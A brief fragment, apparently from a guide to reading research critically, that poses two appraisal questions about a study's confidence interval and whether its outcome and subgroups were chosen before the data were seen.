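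- How wide is the interval around the figure, and how large an effect could the study have missed?
- Did the researchers choose this outcome, and any subgroup it applies to, before they saw the data?
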